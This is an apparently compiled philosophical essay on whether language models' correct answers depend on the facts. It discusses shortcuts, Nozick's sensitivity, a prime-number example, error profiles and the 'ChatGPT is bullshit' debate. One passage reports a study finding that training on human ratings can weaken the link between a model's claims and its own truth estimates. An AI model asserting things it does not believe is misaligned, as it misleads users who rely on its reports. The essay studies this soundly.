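# Whether AI systems can be right without responding to truth, and how their errors differ from human errors

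## What it means for a correct answer to respond to the truth

An answer is truth-responsive if it depends on the fact it is about, rather than on other things that usually accompany that fact. The distinction applies to people, measuring instruments and computer programs, and philosophers had discussed it for decades before anyone applied it to chatbots. Researchers now apply it to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and to vision-language models, which also take images as input.

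Suppose an image-recognition program is trained on photographs in which most cows stand on green grass and most camels on beige sand. If it sorts the pictures by background colour, it will be right about nearly all of them, but it will call a cow on a beach a camel. The grass is a cue, a feature of the input that usually goes with the right answer but does not make it right. Sorting by background is a shortcut, a way of answering that relies on a cue and fails when the cue points to the wrong answer. In the version that *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes, the program also memorises the few beach cows in its training set as exceptions, so it makes no errors in training and its mistakes appear only on new pictures.

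The best language models are often right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such a score measures how many answers were correct, but not whether the model was responding to the facts or to some cue.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

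The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, are random, and run it over a very large body of text. At each position the training program looks up the token that actually follows and computes the loss:

loss = −log (probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, which measures surprise. Lopez-Paz calculates the loss for a choice between two options, using natural logarithms. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.51 it is 0.67, at 0.49 it is 0.71, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A confident mistake thus produces a far larger loss than a hesitant one, while the step from 0.51 to 0.49, which turns a right answer into a wrong one, hardly changes the loss. In *Why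 Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the quantity that pretraining minimises as the expected value of −log p̂(x), or average surprise, where x is a text from the training distribution and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it.

The "right option" in pretraining is whatever comes next in the document. If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the target at the last word is "Sydney", and a model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.04 has a loss of 3.2 on that word.

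Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people rate or compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as code with unit tests or proofs in a formal language, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The philosopher Brett Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that such checks act on the model only during training. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker cannot establish from that training alone whether a figure it produces later is right.

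Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text written before the final answer. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the model can use earlier results in later steps. To illustrate the benefit, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give the number without commentary. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that does produce a reasoning trace, spelled the word out, checked each letter and arrived at 1.

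### Four properties of an answering process

Correctness is a property of one answer on one occasion. For example, a clock that stopped at ten past four still gives the correct time twice a day.

*Reliability* is the share of answers that are right over some range of occasions. Someone who reads the stopped clock at random moments will get the right minute about once in 720 readings, whereas a working thermometer may be right to within a degree every day of the year. But a source can be highly reliable without any link to the fact. A thermometer jammed at 18 degrees is right every day if it hangs in an archive where the air-conditioning holds the room at 18 degrees, but it would still show 18 if the cooling failed.

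The jammed thermometer lacks *truth-sensitivity*. A process is truth-sensitive if its answer would be different if the fact were different, but the same if only irrelevant things were different. A working thermometer meets both conditions because it would show a higher temperature in a warmer room and the same temperature if somebody repainted the walls.

This definition adapts an idea from the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), considered a person S who believes a true statement p, and asked what more it takes for S to know that p. He proposed two conditionals, which now go by the names that Williams (2017), in *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock*, explains:

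- Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe that p.

Both concern situations close to the actual one, not every imaginable situation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a belief is true by accident, there is a close situation in which the belief is false and the person still holds it. Someone who reads the stopped clock at ten past four is in that position, because she would still have believed it was ten past four if she had looked at a quarter past.

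Adherence, the condition that S would believe p if p were true, requires more than that p is true and S believes it. Nozick added it because of a case in which a man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain and happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. The fact is among the causes of his belief, and sensitivity holds because he would not have the belief outside the tank. But adherence fails, because the operators could just as well have made him believe the opposite while he was in the tank. A fact can therefore help cause an answer that does not reliably respond to it.

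Whether the conditionals hold can also depend on the surroundings. In an example Nozick takes from Gail Stine, a driver named Henry sees a barn from the road and believes it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies of barns, the object might well have been a copy had it not been a barn, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn. If the copies are in another country, they make no difference. Henry's eyesight and reasoning are the same in both cases. Becker and Black, who find earlier forms of the idea in Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976), describe its core as a capacity to discriminate. What Henry has to discriminate from a barn depends on what is around him.

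Nozick's conditionals concern beliefs. To apply them to a language model, one can replace beliefs with answers, which avoids deciding whether a machine has beliefs. One also has to look at more than a single statement. Williams (2018) discusses a counterexample to Nozick's analysis called Backward Clock, which he and Neil Sinhababu published in 2015. A clock runs backwards at normal speed, and someone happens to read it when its hands show the correct time. Had she looked a minute later, the hands would have shown a time one minute earlier, so she would not have held the same belief about the time. Sensitivity therefore holds, and so does adherence. Still, she does not know what time it is, and the clock would have misled her at almost any other moment. When a process answers many questions, then, its answer has to change to the new correct one when the fact changes, not just to a different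 one.

Without a search tool or a document in its input, a model answers according to what the facts were when people wrote its training texts, not what they are when someone asks. If Australia had chosen another capital a century ago, those texts would have been different, and so would the model's answer. Reynolds calls this sort of inherited constraint derivative answerability, and grants it only where training preserves the effects of corrections people once made by checking claims against the facts. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so if Australia moved its capital tomorrow, such a model would still answer Canberra.

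A thermometer can be truth-sensitive without being *responsive to truth as such*. If its sensor ages and every reading comes out two degrees too high, it cannot detect the fault. A process is responsive to truth as such if it holds its answers to the standard of being true, and so checks, corrects or withholds them whatever the subject or cue. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, including whether it requires beliefs or a concern for truth.

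Reynolds offers one account of this checking and correcting, which he calls corrective control. He ascribes it to a whole arrangement, which consists of the model and the records, tools, sensors and human reviewers connected to it for a given task. Changes in the facts must reach the arrangement, and it must be able to detect a discrepancy through a check that does not simply repeat the original error. The discrepancy must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must improve the output in time to matter. If a separately calibrated monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted, but the staff ignore every alert, the arrangement lacks corrective control because no response follows. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code does have a way to correct its mistakes, at least those that running the code exposes.

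An arrangement can have corrective control for one target, such as code, and lack it for another, such as history. This makes corrective control a weaker condition than the phrase "whatever the subject" implies. Reynolds also uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick did, to mean any patterned support that lets success survive checks and changed conditions.

### A worked example: which numbers are prime

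A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose someone sorts the 90 two-digit numbers into primes and composites (numbers with other divisors) by looking only at the last digit. She calls a number prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and composite otherwise.

Her method is partly sound. A two-digit number that ends in an even digit is divisible by 2, and one that ends in 5 is divisible by 5, so she is right every time she answers "composite". Of the 36 numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 21 are prime. She wrongly calls the other 15 prime: 21, 27, 33, 39, 49, 51, 57, 63, 69, 77, 81, 87, 91, 93 and 99. She is right on 75 of the 90 numbers, or 83%.

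Her 15 errors are exactly the ones we would expect from a method that excludes multiples of 2 and 5 and does nothing else. None is even or a multiple of 5, so she has some way of excluding those numbers. Twelve are multiples of 3, including 21 and 27, and a person who tried dividing by 3 would hardly miss all of them. The other three, 49, 77 and 91, are multiples of 7. This pattern rules out that she understands primes and is a little careless, which somebody who saw only her score might think. Her correct answers could not have revealed her rule, since a person who understood primes would have given the same ones.

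She can repair the method by also excluding multiples of 3, and then multiples of 7. Every remaining error, in both ranges below, is a composite that she calls prime.

| Rule for calling a number prime | Right on two-digit numbers (of 90) | Right on three-digit numbers (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 75 | 683 |
| ... and is not a multiple of 3 | 87 (wrong on 49, 77, 91) | 803 |
| ... and is not a multiple of 7 | 90 | 837 |

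With both repairs, the rule makes no errors until 121, which is 11 × 11. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. For a composite below 121, that factor can only be 2, 3, 5 or 7, and the repaired rule excludes multiples of all four. The rule is therefore a provably sound procedure from 10 to 120. On three-digit numbers, it is a shortcut that wrongly accepts 63 composites, beginning with 121, 143 and 169. Whether the same rule counts as a shortcut depends on the range over which someone tests it.

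So no test on two-digit numbers can distinguish the repaired rule from the general procedure of dividing by every prime up to the square root, or from a memorised list of the 21 primes. Lopez-Paz describes the same situation in a neural network that adds three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four digits. The network may have stored a table of sums, or it may carry digits correctly only up to the length it trained on. The training loss does not distinguish these possibilities. A similar example from science is Newtonian physics, on which Lopez-Paz quotes a later book of Nozick's. It is false as a general theory but predicts well wherever its results are close to those of relativity.

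Someone who knows why the divisors stopped at 7 and someone who has only the rule would give the same answer for every number up to 120, but they would differ at 121. The first would see that 121 is outside the range those divisors cover and would try 11 or decline to answer, while the second would answer "prime".

The example also shows how to test for truth-sensitivity in mathematics. Mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, so it makes little sense to ask what the last-digit method would have yielded if 53 had been composite, but one can apply the method to other numbers. For 54 it correctly gives "composite", but for 51 it still gives "prime", although 51 is 3 × 17. The method tracks divisibility by 2 and 5, which is part of what determines whether a number is prime. Its result also depends on the notation, which has no bearing on whether a number is prime. In base 8, fifty-three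 is written 65, and a person who applied the last-digit rule to that numeral would call the number composite, whereas division gives the same result in any notation.

### The error profile

A different person might know the primes up to 29 by heart and call every larger number composite. He would get the 15 two-digit primes above 29 wrong and make no other mistakes. His score would be 75 out of 90, the same as that of the last-digit method, but the two would have no errors in common.

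An error profile records how often a reasoner errs, on which problems, in what form and with what confidence. The score records only how often. These two people err equally often, but she calls composites prime when they have no factor of 2 or 5, while he calls primes from 31 upwards composite. Errors in free-text answers can differ much more in form, because a wrong answer can be a near miss, a common misconception or an invented source.

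Reasoners who are otherwise alike can differ in confidence. Someone using the last-digit method would call 91 prime as confidently as 97, though only 97 is prime. The man with the memorised list might be unsure about numbers above 29, and if he says so, a listener knows which of his answers to check. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

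Inferring a reasoner's method from its errors requires enough errors. Fifteen were plenty to identify the last-digit method, but a single wrong answer on 91 could have come from that method, from the version that also excludes multiples of 3, or from a moment's inattention in someone who knows how to test for primes. Two reasoners will also share some errors by coincidence, so comparing them requires statistics as well as lists of errors. All this is harder with accurate models because they make few errors. A score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, leaves about eight wrong answers to examine.

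## The argument that language models are indifferent to truth, and the replies

The best-known argument that chatbots do not respond to truth is "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, and they apply it to correct answers as well as mistakes. If they are right, a chatbot that correctly names the capital of France is bullshitting as much as one that invents a court case.

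### Frankfurt's notion of bullshit

In *On Bullshit* (1986, reissued as a book in 2005), Frankfurt distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar wants others to believe something he thinks is false, so he has to pay attention to what he takes the truth to be. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, though it may be. For example, a student who has not done the reading but wants to sound well informed may say several true things about the book, because true remarks often sound convincing.

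In most of the essay, Frankfurt requires only indifference to the truth for bullshit. In one passage, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he also requires a kind of deception by the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student might pretend to be discussing a book when he is really trying to get through the seminar.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater turn these two descriptions into two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Hard bullshit includes that intention. They defend counting both as bullshit partly by citing Frankfurt's own examples. In one, Fania Pascal tells Wittgenstein that she feels like a dog that has been run over, and she is surely not trying to deceive him about her knowledge of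 how such a dog feels.

### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit can be set out in five steps:

1. Text is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
4. If it has intentions, they follow from its design. Its developers built it to produce text that resembles human writing, so it aims to be convincing rather than accurate.
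5. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its text is true, and the text is bullshit.

One objection is that rocks also lack intentions, and nobody calls them bullshitters. "ChatGPT is Bullshit" replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like statements of fact, and that its design makes it good at this. The paper accepts that likely text will be true more often than chance, because people write truths more often than chance. But it argues that the same holds for human bullshitters, who include some truth because it makes them more convincing.

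They are more tentative about hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing a purpose, as natural selection gave the heart the purpose of pumping blood. If ChatGPT has such a purpose, they argue, it is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, and it would then be misleading people about what it is doing. They concede that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

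### Whether the training objective settles what a model responds to

The fourth step infers what a trained model responds to from what its developers trained it to do. This inference is unreliable. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and one result was eyes that respond to light. Similarly, a network that predicts text containing sums can lower its loss by learning to add or by memorising common sums, and the training objective does not determine which it will do.

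Training a system only on true answers also doesn't guarantee that it will respond to truth. The image program that sorted cows from camels was trained on correct labels, but it learned a shortcut, which was to respond to grass. A training objective that makes no reference to truth can still produce a process that is sensitive to it.

The political theorist Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, makes a similar point with a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that models can track truth indirectly, and that how well they do so depends on their training data and fine-tuning. But indirect tracking can fail without warning. Near the magnetic pole, a compass can point well away from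 geographic north, and nothing in the needle shows the error.

The word "indifferent" can mean that a speaker does not care about the truth, or that what the speaker says carries no information about it. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, shifts between these meanings. He argues that a model naming the capital of Canada does not care about giving the right answer, because "There's nothing there to do the caring." He then compares a liar and a bullshitter who both claim to have slept three hours. If you know that the liar always understates his sleep, you can infer that he slept longer than that. You can infer nothing from the bullshitter's claim, because it has no connection to how long he slept.

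Landes is right that we can conclude nothing from the bullshitter's number, but a model's answers need not be equally uninformative. A thermometer does not care about the temperature, yet its reading is good evidence of it. Similarly, if a model correctly answers 96% of a set of science questions, its answer to a question drawn from that set is good evidence, even if the model is indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue at most that models do not care about truth. They would need a separate argument to show that models' answers do not depend on the facts.

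Their description of training also leaves out much of what developers now do. It covers mainly next-word prediction, whereas post-training also rewards success on checkable tasks. *The Polite Liar* (2025) revises the argument to account for the reward function, the rule that scores a model's outputs during training. It argues that a process is bullshitting if its reward function is indifferent to truth, even if there is no bullshitter. Whether the charge applies then depends on the reward. It applies when a model is rewarded for pleasing a rater who cannot check the answer, but not when it is rewarded for a proof that a program has verified. Even a model trained on a truthful reward can learn a shortcut, so knowing the reward function is not enough to establish what the finished model responds to.

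The argument for hard bullshit has a related difficulty. If selection gives a model its purpose, that purpose depends on what developers selected for. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), the journal article behind his essay, Routledge draws on several theories of function, including Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Developers compare versions of a model on tests of factual accuracy, among other things, and tend to keep the more accurate ones. On Wright's theory, the functions of the model they release could then include giving accurate answers as well as sounding like a person.

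### Whether indifference requires a mind

Being indifferent to something usually means having an attitude towards it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater require only a lack of concern, so they must explain how ChatGPT differs from a rock. Routledge thinks Frankfurt's notion of bullshit requires more. An actor rehearsing a part is indifferent to whether her lines are true, but she is not bullshitting. On his reading, bullshit is objectionable because the speaker pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and a chatbot has no such motive.

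This reply challenges the word "bullshit" more than the claim of indifference. If Routledge is right, chatbots do not threaten respect for truth in the way Frankfurt feared, but their answers might still fail to respond to the facts. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) limits the charge in another way, arguing that people do not expect apologies to track truth as assertions do, so it makes no sense to condemn an apology for indifference to truth or falsity in Frankfurt's exact sense.

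Sarah Fisher, who also replied to the paper in 2024, is willing to grant that a thing without attitudes can be indifferent, but she objects that it may not be able to *say* anything. Speaking requires intentions, so nobody has spoken when wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh" or stones on a beach happen to spell "hi". If a model has no intentions, it says nothing, and so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

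Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention mental states. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a statement that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. She thinks models do this whenever they simply generate likely words, as they do by default. But she argues that a model is no longer bullshitting if a second program checks each statement against reference texts before the user sees it, if the model takes its answer from a retrieved document, or if it passes the question to Wolfram|Alpha, a system that computes answers from formal queries.

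Fisher illustrates the difference with an invented event. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a story that was set in the summer of 1992 and included photographers. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no widely known incident of this kind. It seemed to her that the system had begun to check its outputs, but two responses cannot establish this. Further training could have made such refusals more likely without adding any check, and the same model can give different answers to one prompt because the choice of tokens is partly random.

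Fisher's definition does not require the answer to be true or the source to be reliable. By this definition, a model that starts copying from an unreliable website is no longer bullshitting, although its answers may be no more sensitive to truth than before. Reynolds's corrective control is a stricter condition.

The definition may be too strict in another respect. Someone asked for the capital of France will usually say "Paris" without assessing anything. Fisher leaves open whether her definition should apply to people. If it does, a good deal of ordinary conversation is mindless bullshitting. One could reply that the person assessed the claim earlier, when she learned it, but most people learned it by accepting what a teacher or a book told them. If that counts as assessing the claim, we would need a reason why training on texts by people who had checked their facts does not.

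Fisher also assumes that generating likely words involves no assessment of truth, though she qualifies this with "as far as we know". The network performs a long computation before it assigns probabilities, and some of that computation might distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers test this with truth probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, make indifference measurable by treating a model's probabilities as its beliefs. They ask the model, in a multiple-choice format, whether a statement is true and record the probability p that it gives to "true". They then record whether the model claims the statement when it talks to a user, with y = 1 for a claim that it is true and y = 0 for a claim that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

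BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. An honest speaker has an r near 1, because she claims what she believes. A consistent liar has an r near −1, because he claims the opposite. Both therefore score close to 0, as Frankfurt's contrast between lying and bullshitting would lead us to expect. If the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs, r is near 0 and the index is near 1.

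On the index, indifference can vary between models and between stages of training, so it doesn't follow simply from the fact that a system predicts words. Liang and colleagues did find that training on human ratings could weaken the link between a model's claims and its own estimates of what is true. But the index compares claims with those estimates rather than with the facts, so a model that repeats a common misconception it rates as true scores as well as one that is right.

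### Generation as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a broader case that does not depend on Frankfurt in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe generating text token by token as a walk on a graph. Each token in the vocabulary is a point, each possible step from one token to the next is an edge weighted by its probability given the text so far, and an answer is the resulting path.

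Developers can adjust how the program draws tokens, for instance by making it always choose the most probable one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that such settings change which tokens are chosen without introducing any rule about truth. The output tends to stick to common phrases and familiar associations. In their view, hallucinations are a normal product of this process. A true answer appears only when the probabilities happen to agree with the facts or when some outside mechanism constrains them. They conclude that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations".

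The graph describes how tokens are drawn, but not how the network arrives at the probabilities, which depend on the whole text so far and not only on the last token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of just ten tokens. No network could store a separate probability distribution for each context, so it has to compute the distributions, and the description fits any way of computing them.

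The fact that a language model produces a walk on a graph of tokens cannot show that it is insensitive to truth. A program that sorted primes from composites by trying divisors would also produce such a walk if it gave probability 1 to its answer, and so would one that looked only at the last digit. Yet only trying divisors determines whether a number is prime.

The claim that a language model produces true and false continuations in the same way is trivially true if it means only that the program draws both by the same procedure. A person also uses the same vocal cords for true and false statements, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot tell the two apart. The claim is more interesting if it means that nothing in the network's activity differs systematically between true and false statements. That is an empirical claim, and truth probes could refute it.

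Quattrociocchi and colleagues also divide human judgment into seven stages and match each with a stage in a language model. They find a "fault line" between the two at each stage. The table lists these differences and the evidence that could count against them.

| Fault line | What Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold about language models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from text alone, without perception or social experience | Vision-language models also take images, although the authors regard this access as derivative |
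| Parsing | They cut text into tokens mechanically, which captures little of its meaning | Evidence that later layers of the network recover what the cutting obscured |
| Experience | They have statistical associations but no intuitive physics or psychology | Correct answers about new physical or social situations where familiar wording suggests a wrong one |
| Motivation | They have no aims or preferences of their own | No agreed test, since it depends on what counts as having an aim |
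| Causality | They rely on correlations and build no causal explanations | Correct predictions of what an intervention would do in a causal system the model has never met |
| Metacognition | They cannot monitor their uncertainty and must always produce an output | Internal signals or stated confidence that predict which answers are wrong |
| Value | Their judgments involve no values, stakes or accountability | No agreed test, since it depends on what counts as a value or a stake |

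The claims about experience, causality and metacognition are the most clearly empirical, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues state them without qualification. They write that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot realise that they do not know something. One model whose internal signals reliably predicted its own errors would refute that. A model must output some token, but it can output the sentence "I don't know", and the relevant test is whether it does so mainly when it would otherwise be wrong.

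The studies cited on causality found that models did much worse on hypothetical or unseen causal relationships than on familiar ones. This drop is good evidence that the models relied partly on familiar associations, but it does not show that they had no causal model at all unless performance fell to the level that associations alone would produce.

The argument about parsing compares all of human perception with only the first step of a language model. A tokeniser might split "therapist" into pieces that spell "the rapist", and it does not infer objects or intentions, but neither does the retina. The comparison has to include the later stages of processing in both humans and models.

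Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term Epistemia for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating whether something is true. They hold that it persists even when a system's answers are accurate and calibrated, and that search tools and databases make a system more convincing but not more knowledgeable. Fisher would say a model that takes its answers from such sources has stopped bullshitting. No result about accuracy could settle this disagreement. Evidence that models can track their own reliability would refute Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about metacognition, but they could still maintain that users don't judge for themselves, which could be true even if the model were highly sensitive to truth.

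Their description of people is also rather favourable. They acknowledge that human judgment is slow, imperfect and biased, but they credit people with causal models and the ability to suspend belief. Yet the same article cites research in which people treated fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. Jurors in a mock trial found more confident witnesses more credible. In another experiment, participants trusted a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Unlike a thermometer, these participants could learn to correct for a misleading cue, but at first they relied on it.

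### The demand for a concept of error

Some philosophers think that reliable discrimination is never enough for belief. Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find no coin. According to Davidson, to be surprised you must be aware that what you believed differs from how things turned out. That requires the concept of a belief as something that can be false, and with it the concept of an objective truth that does not depend on what you think.

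Davidson argued that this idea requires language. People acquire the contrast between true and false belief by communicating with others about a shared world, where they can find that they disagree about the same object. He did not claim to have a proof that nothing else could supply that contrast. He also warned that describing a thing in mental terms can be useful without being true. For example, someone might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane.

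Critics can object to the first part of the argument. A dog that finds its bowl empty may stop, sniff and search, which looks like a response to a failed expectation, and it is not obvious that the dog also needs a thought about its earlier thought. Davidson could answer that the dog's expectations have changed but that it is not surprised in his sense. But then his example of surprise no longer independently supports his conclusion, because only someone who already accepts his account of belief will insist that surprise requires this second thought.

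Language models readily write sentences such as "I was mistaken". Davidson's argument gives no reason to take such a sentence at face value, since a model could learn when people write it without grasping what it means. It would be better evidence if a model could distinguish what someone believes from what is true across many kinds of question, and researchers have built tests of this. Even consistent success would not show that the model meets Davidson's condition about a shared world, which a system trained only on text does not obviously meet.

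Ordinary adults have the concept of error, although they don't think about whether they might be wrong each time they reach for a light switch. Young children are a harder case, because they usually don't pass the standard tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief until about the age of four. If those tests measure the concept Davidson had in mind, his demand implies that a two-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed does not believe they are there. Many people will regard this as a reason to reject the demand, at least as a condition on belief.

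John Haugeland added commitment to the demand. He had complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) he described the commitment he thought they lacked. To perceive something as a chess piece, a player must be ready to treat some apparent moves as impossible. If a rook seems to have moved diagonally, she has to find out whether she misread the position or someone cheated, and if neither explanation works, she may have to conclude that they are not playing chess. Haugeland thought science works in a similar way. A researcher whose measurement contradicts an accepted law must check the instrument, then her technique, and may eventually have to give up the law.

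Brian Cantwell Smith built on this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at. Judgment requires a system to care about getting things right and to hold its descriptions accountable to the world, correcting them when the two conflict. Smith wrote before the release of ChatGPT, but his distinction does not depend on how well a system performs, so better reckoning alone would not amount to judgment.

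Part of Smith's demand can be tested by observation. When a model revises its code after an error message, it is correcting its first attempt in response to what happened when the code ran. This is corrective control in Reynolds's sense, but only for one kind of task. To be responsive to truth as such, a model would need the same control in every subject. The rest of Smith's demand, that the system should care, is harder to test because a system that doesn't care could behave the same way.

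People meet the observable part unevenly. Scientists investigate anomalous measurements, and an accountant may spend an evening on a discrepancy of one euro, but the same accountant may repeat a rumour about a neighbour without asking where it came from. Few people hold their answers to the standard of truth on every subject. Most adults seem to have a general capacity to do so, which they exercise when the stakes or the circumstances prompt them. A fair comparison would depend on whether models have this capacity, not on whether they exercise it in every answer.

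### Reliable processes and the function of internal states

Reliabilists hold that a person can know something without having a concept of error. Alvin Goldman argued in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, with some qualifications about other processes the person could have used. Perception and memory tend to produce true beliefs, whereas wishful thinking and hasty generalisation do not. The person need not know how the process works or be able to defend it. Most people cannot explain how they recognise a friend's face, but it would be odd to deny that they know who it is.

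The simplest form of this demand is weaker than truth-sensitivity, and the jammed thermometer in the archive would meet it. Goldman's 1976 account also required a capacity to discriminate. A model could in principle satisfy either version if we apply it to answers instead of beliefs.

Laurence BonJour (1980) objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. His clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman is irrational to accept this belief, since from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch. People who agree want something closer to what Davidson and Smith describe. Others can reply that animals and small children seem to know a great deal without any view of their own reliability.

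Reliability also depends on how one describes the process, a difficulty that Goldman recognised. When a model answers "Canberra", the process might be "answering questions from its parameters", "answering questions about geography" or "answering questions about facts that appear in thousands of documents". The share of right answers could differ for each. Human memory raises the same problem, since someone may know the capitals of Europe well and those of Central Asia poorly. An overall test score therefore does not determine how reliable the process behind a particular answer was.

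Reliabilism doesn't explain how activity inside a network could be about Canberra. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for earlier AI systems in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each string of characters and find more strings, but seems to have no way of learning what any of them refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for current models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than symbols. It distinguishes five senses of "grounding" and argues that the central one is referential, meaning the connection between an internal state and the thing it stands for.

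Their solution relies on theories that explain what a state represents by its causal history. A standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. Cells in its visual system respond to small dark moving things, and natural selection preserved them because this helped frogs catch food. On such theories, the cells' function is to indicate flies, and that function sets the standard of correctness. If the cells respond to a lead pellet, they misrepresent it, even though the frog has no concept of error.

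Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give some language models a suitable history, especially those trained further on human ratings. Raters at least sometimes compare answers with the world, and training then changes the network's internal states accordingly. If a state persists because it helped the model give answers that fitted the facts, it can acquire the function of tracking those facts. They conclude that a model trained only on text can have grounded states, and that training on images does not guarantee them. This contradicts the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that starting from text alone is a basic defect.

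Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately limit their argument and do not claim that models understand language or have "any conception of truth or falsity". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what referential grounding achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would make a model's internal states correct or incorrect in their own right, rather than only under a reader's interpretation. It would not make the model responsive to truth as such, because the frog's cells also have a standard of correctness, even though the frog does not check whether what they detect is a fly.

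Human perception meets this condition easily, since it has a long history of selection. Beliefs about the capital of Australia have no such history, so their function must come from learning, much as it would for a model. Whether a function comes from selection or from learning, it can be unclear what that function is. Philosophers have long disputed whether the frog's cells indicate flies or just small dark moving things. Almost all such things in the frog's natural surroundings were food, so selection would have preserved the cells on either description. Similarly, if training preserved a state in a model because raters approved of the results, the state's function may be to track the facts or to track what raters find convincing. The training history fits both descriptions wherever the raters could recognise the truth and rewarded it.

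## What training rewards, and when that leads to truth

Pretraining rewards prediction, not truth, but the resulting models still answer many questions correctly. This is partly because people usually write the truth about familiar matters, so the most common answer is often right. But if models only repeated the most common answer, they would also repeat common mistakes, and they would have no basis for answering questions their training texts didn't cover.

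### The argument from systematicity

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect more in 2024, when he said that "There's some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world" and that lies do not fit into it. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz examines the assumption behind this remark, that truths are consistent and coherent. They are consistent if they never contradict each other, and coherent if they support each other, so that one can infer some from the rest.

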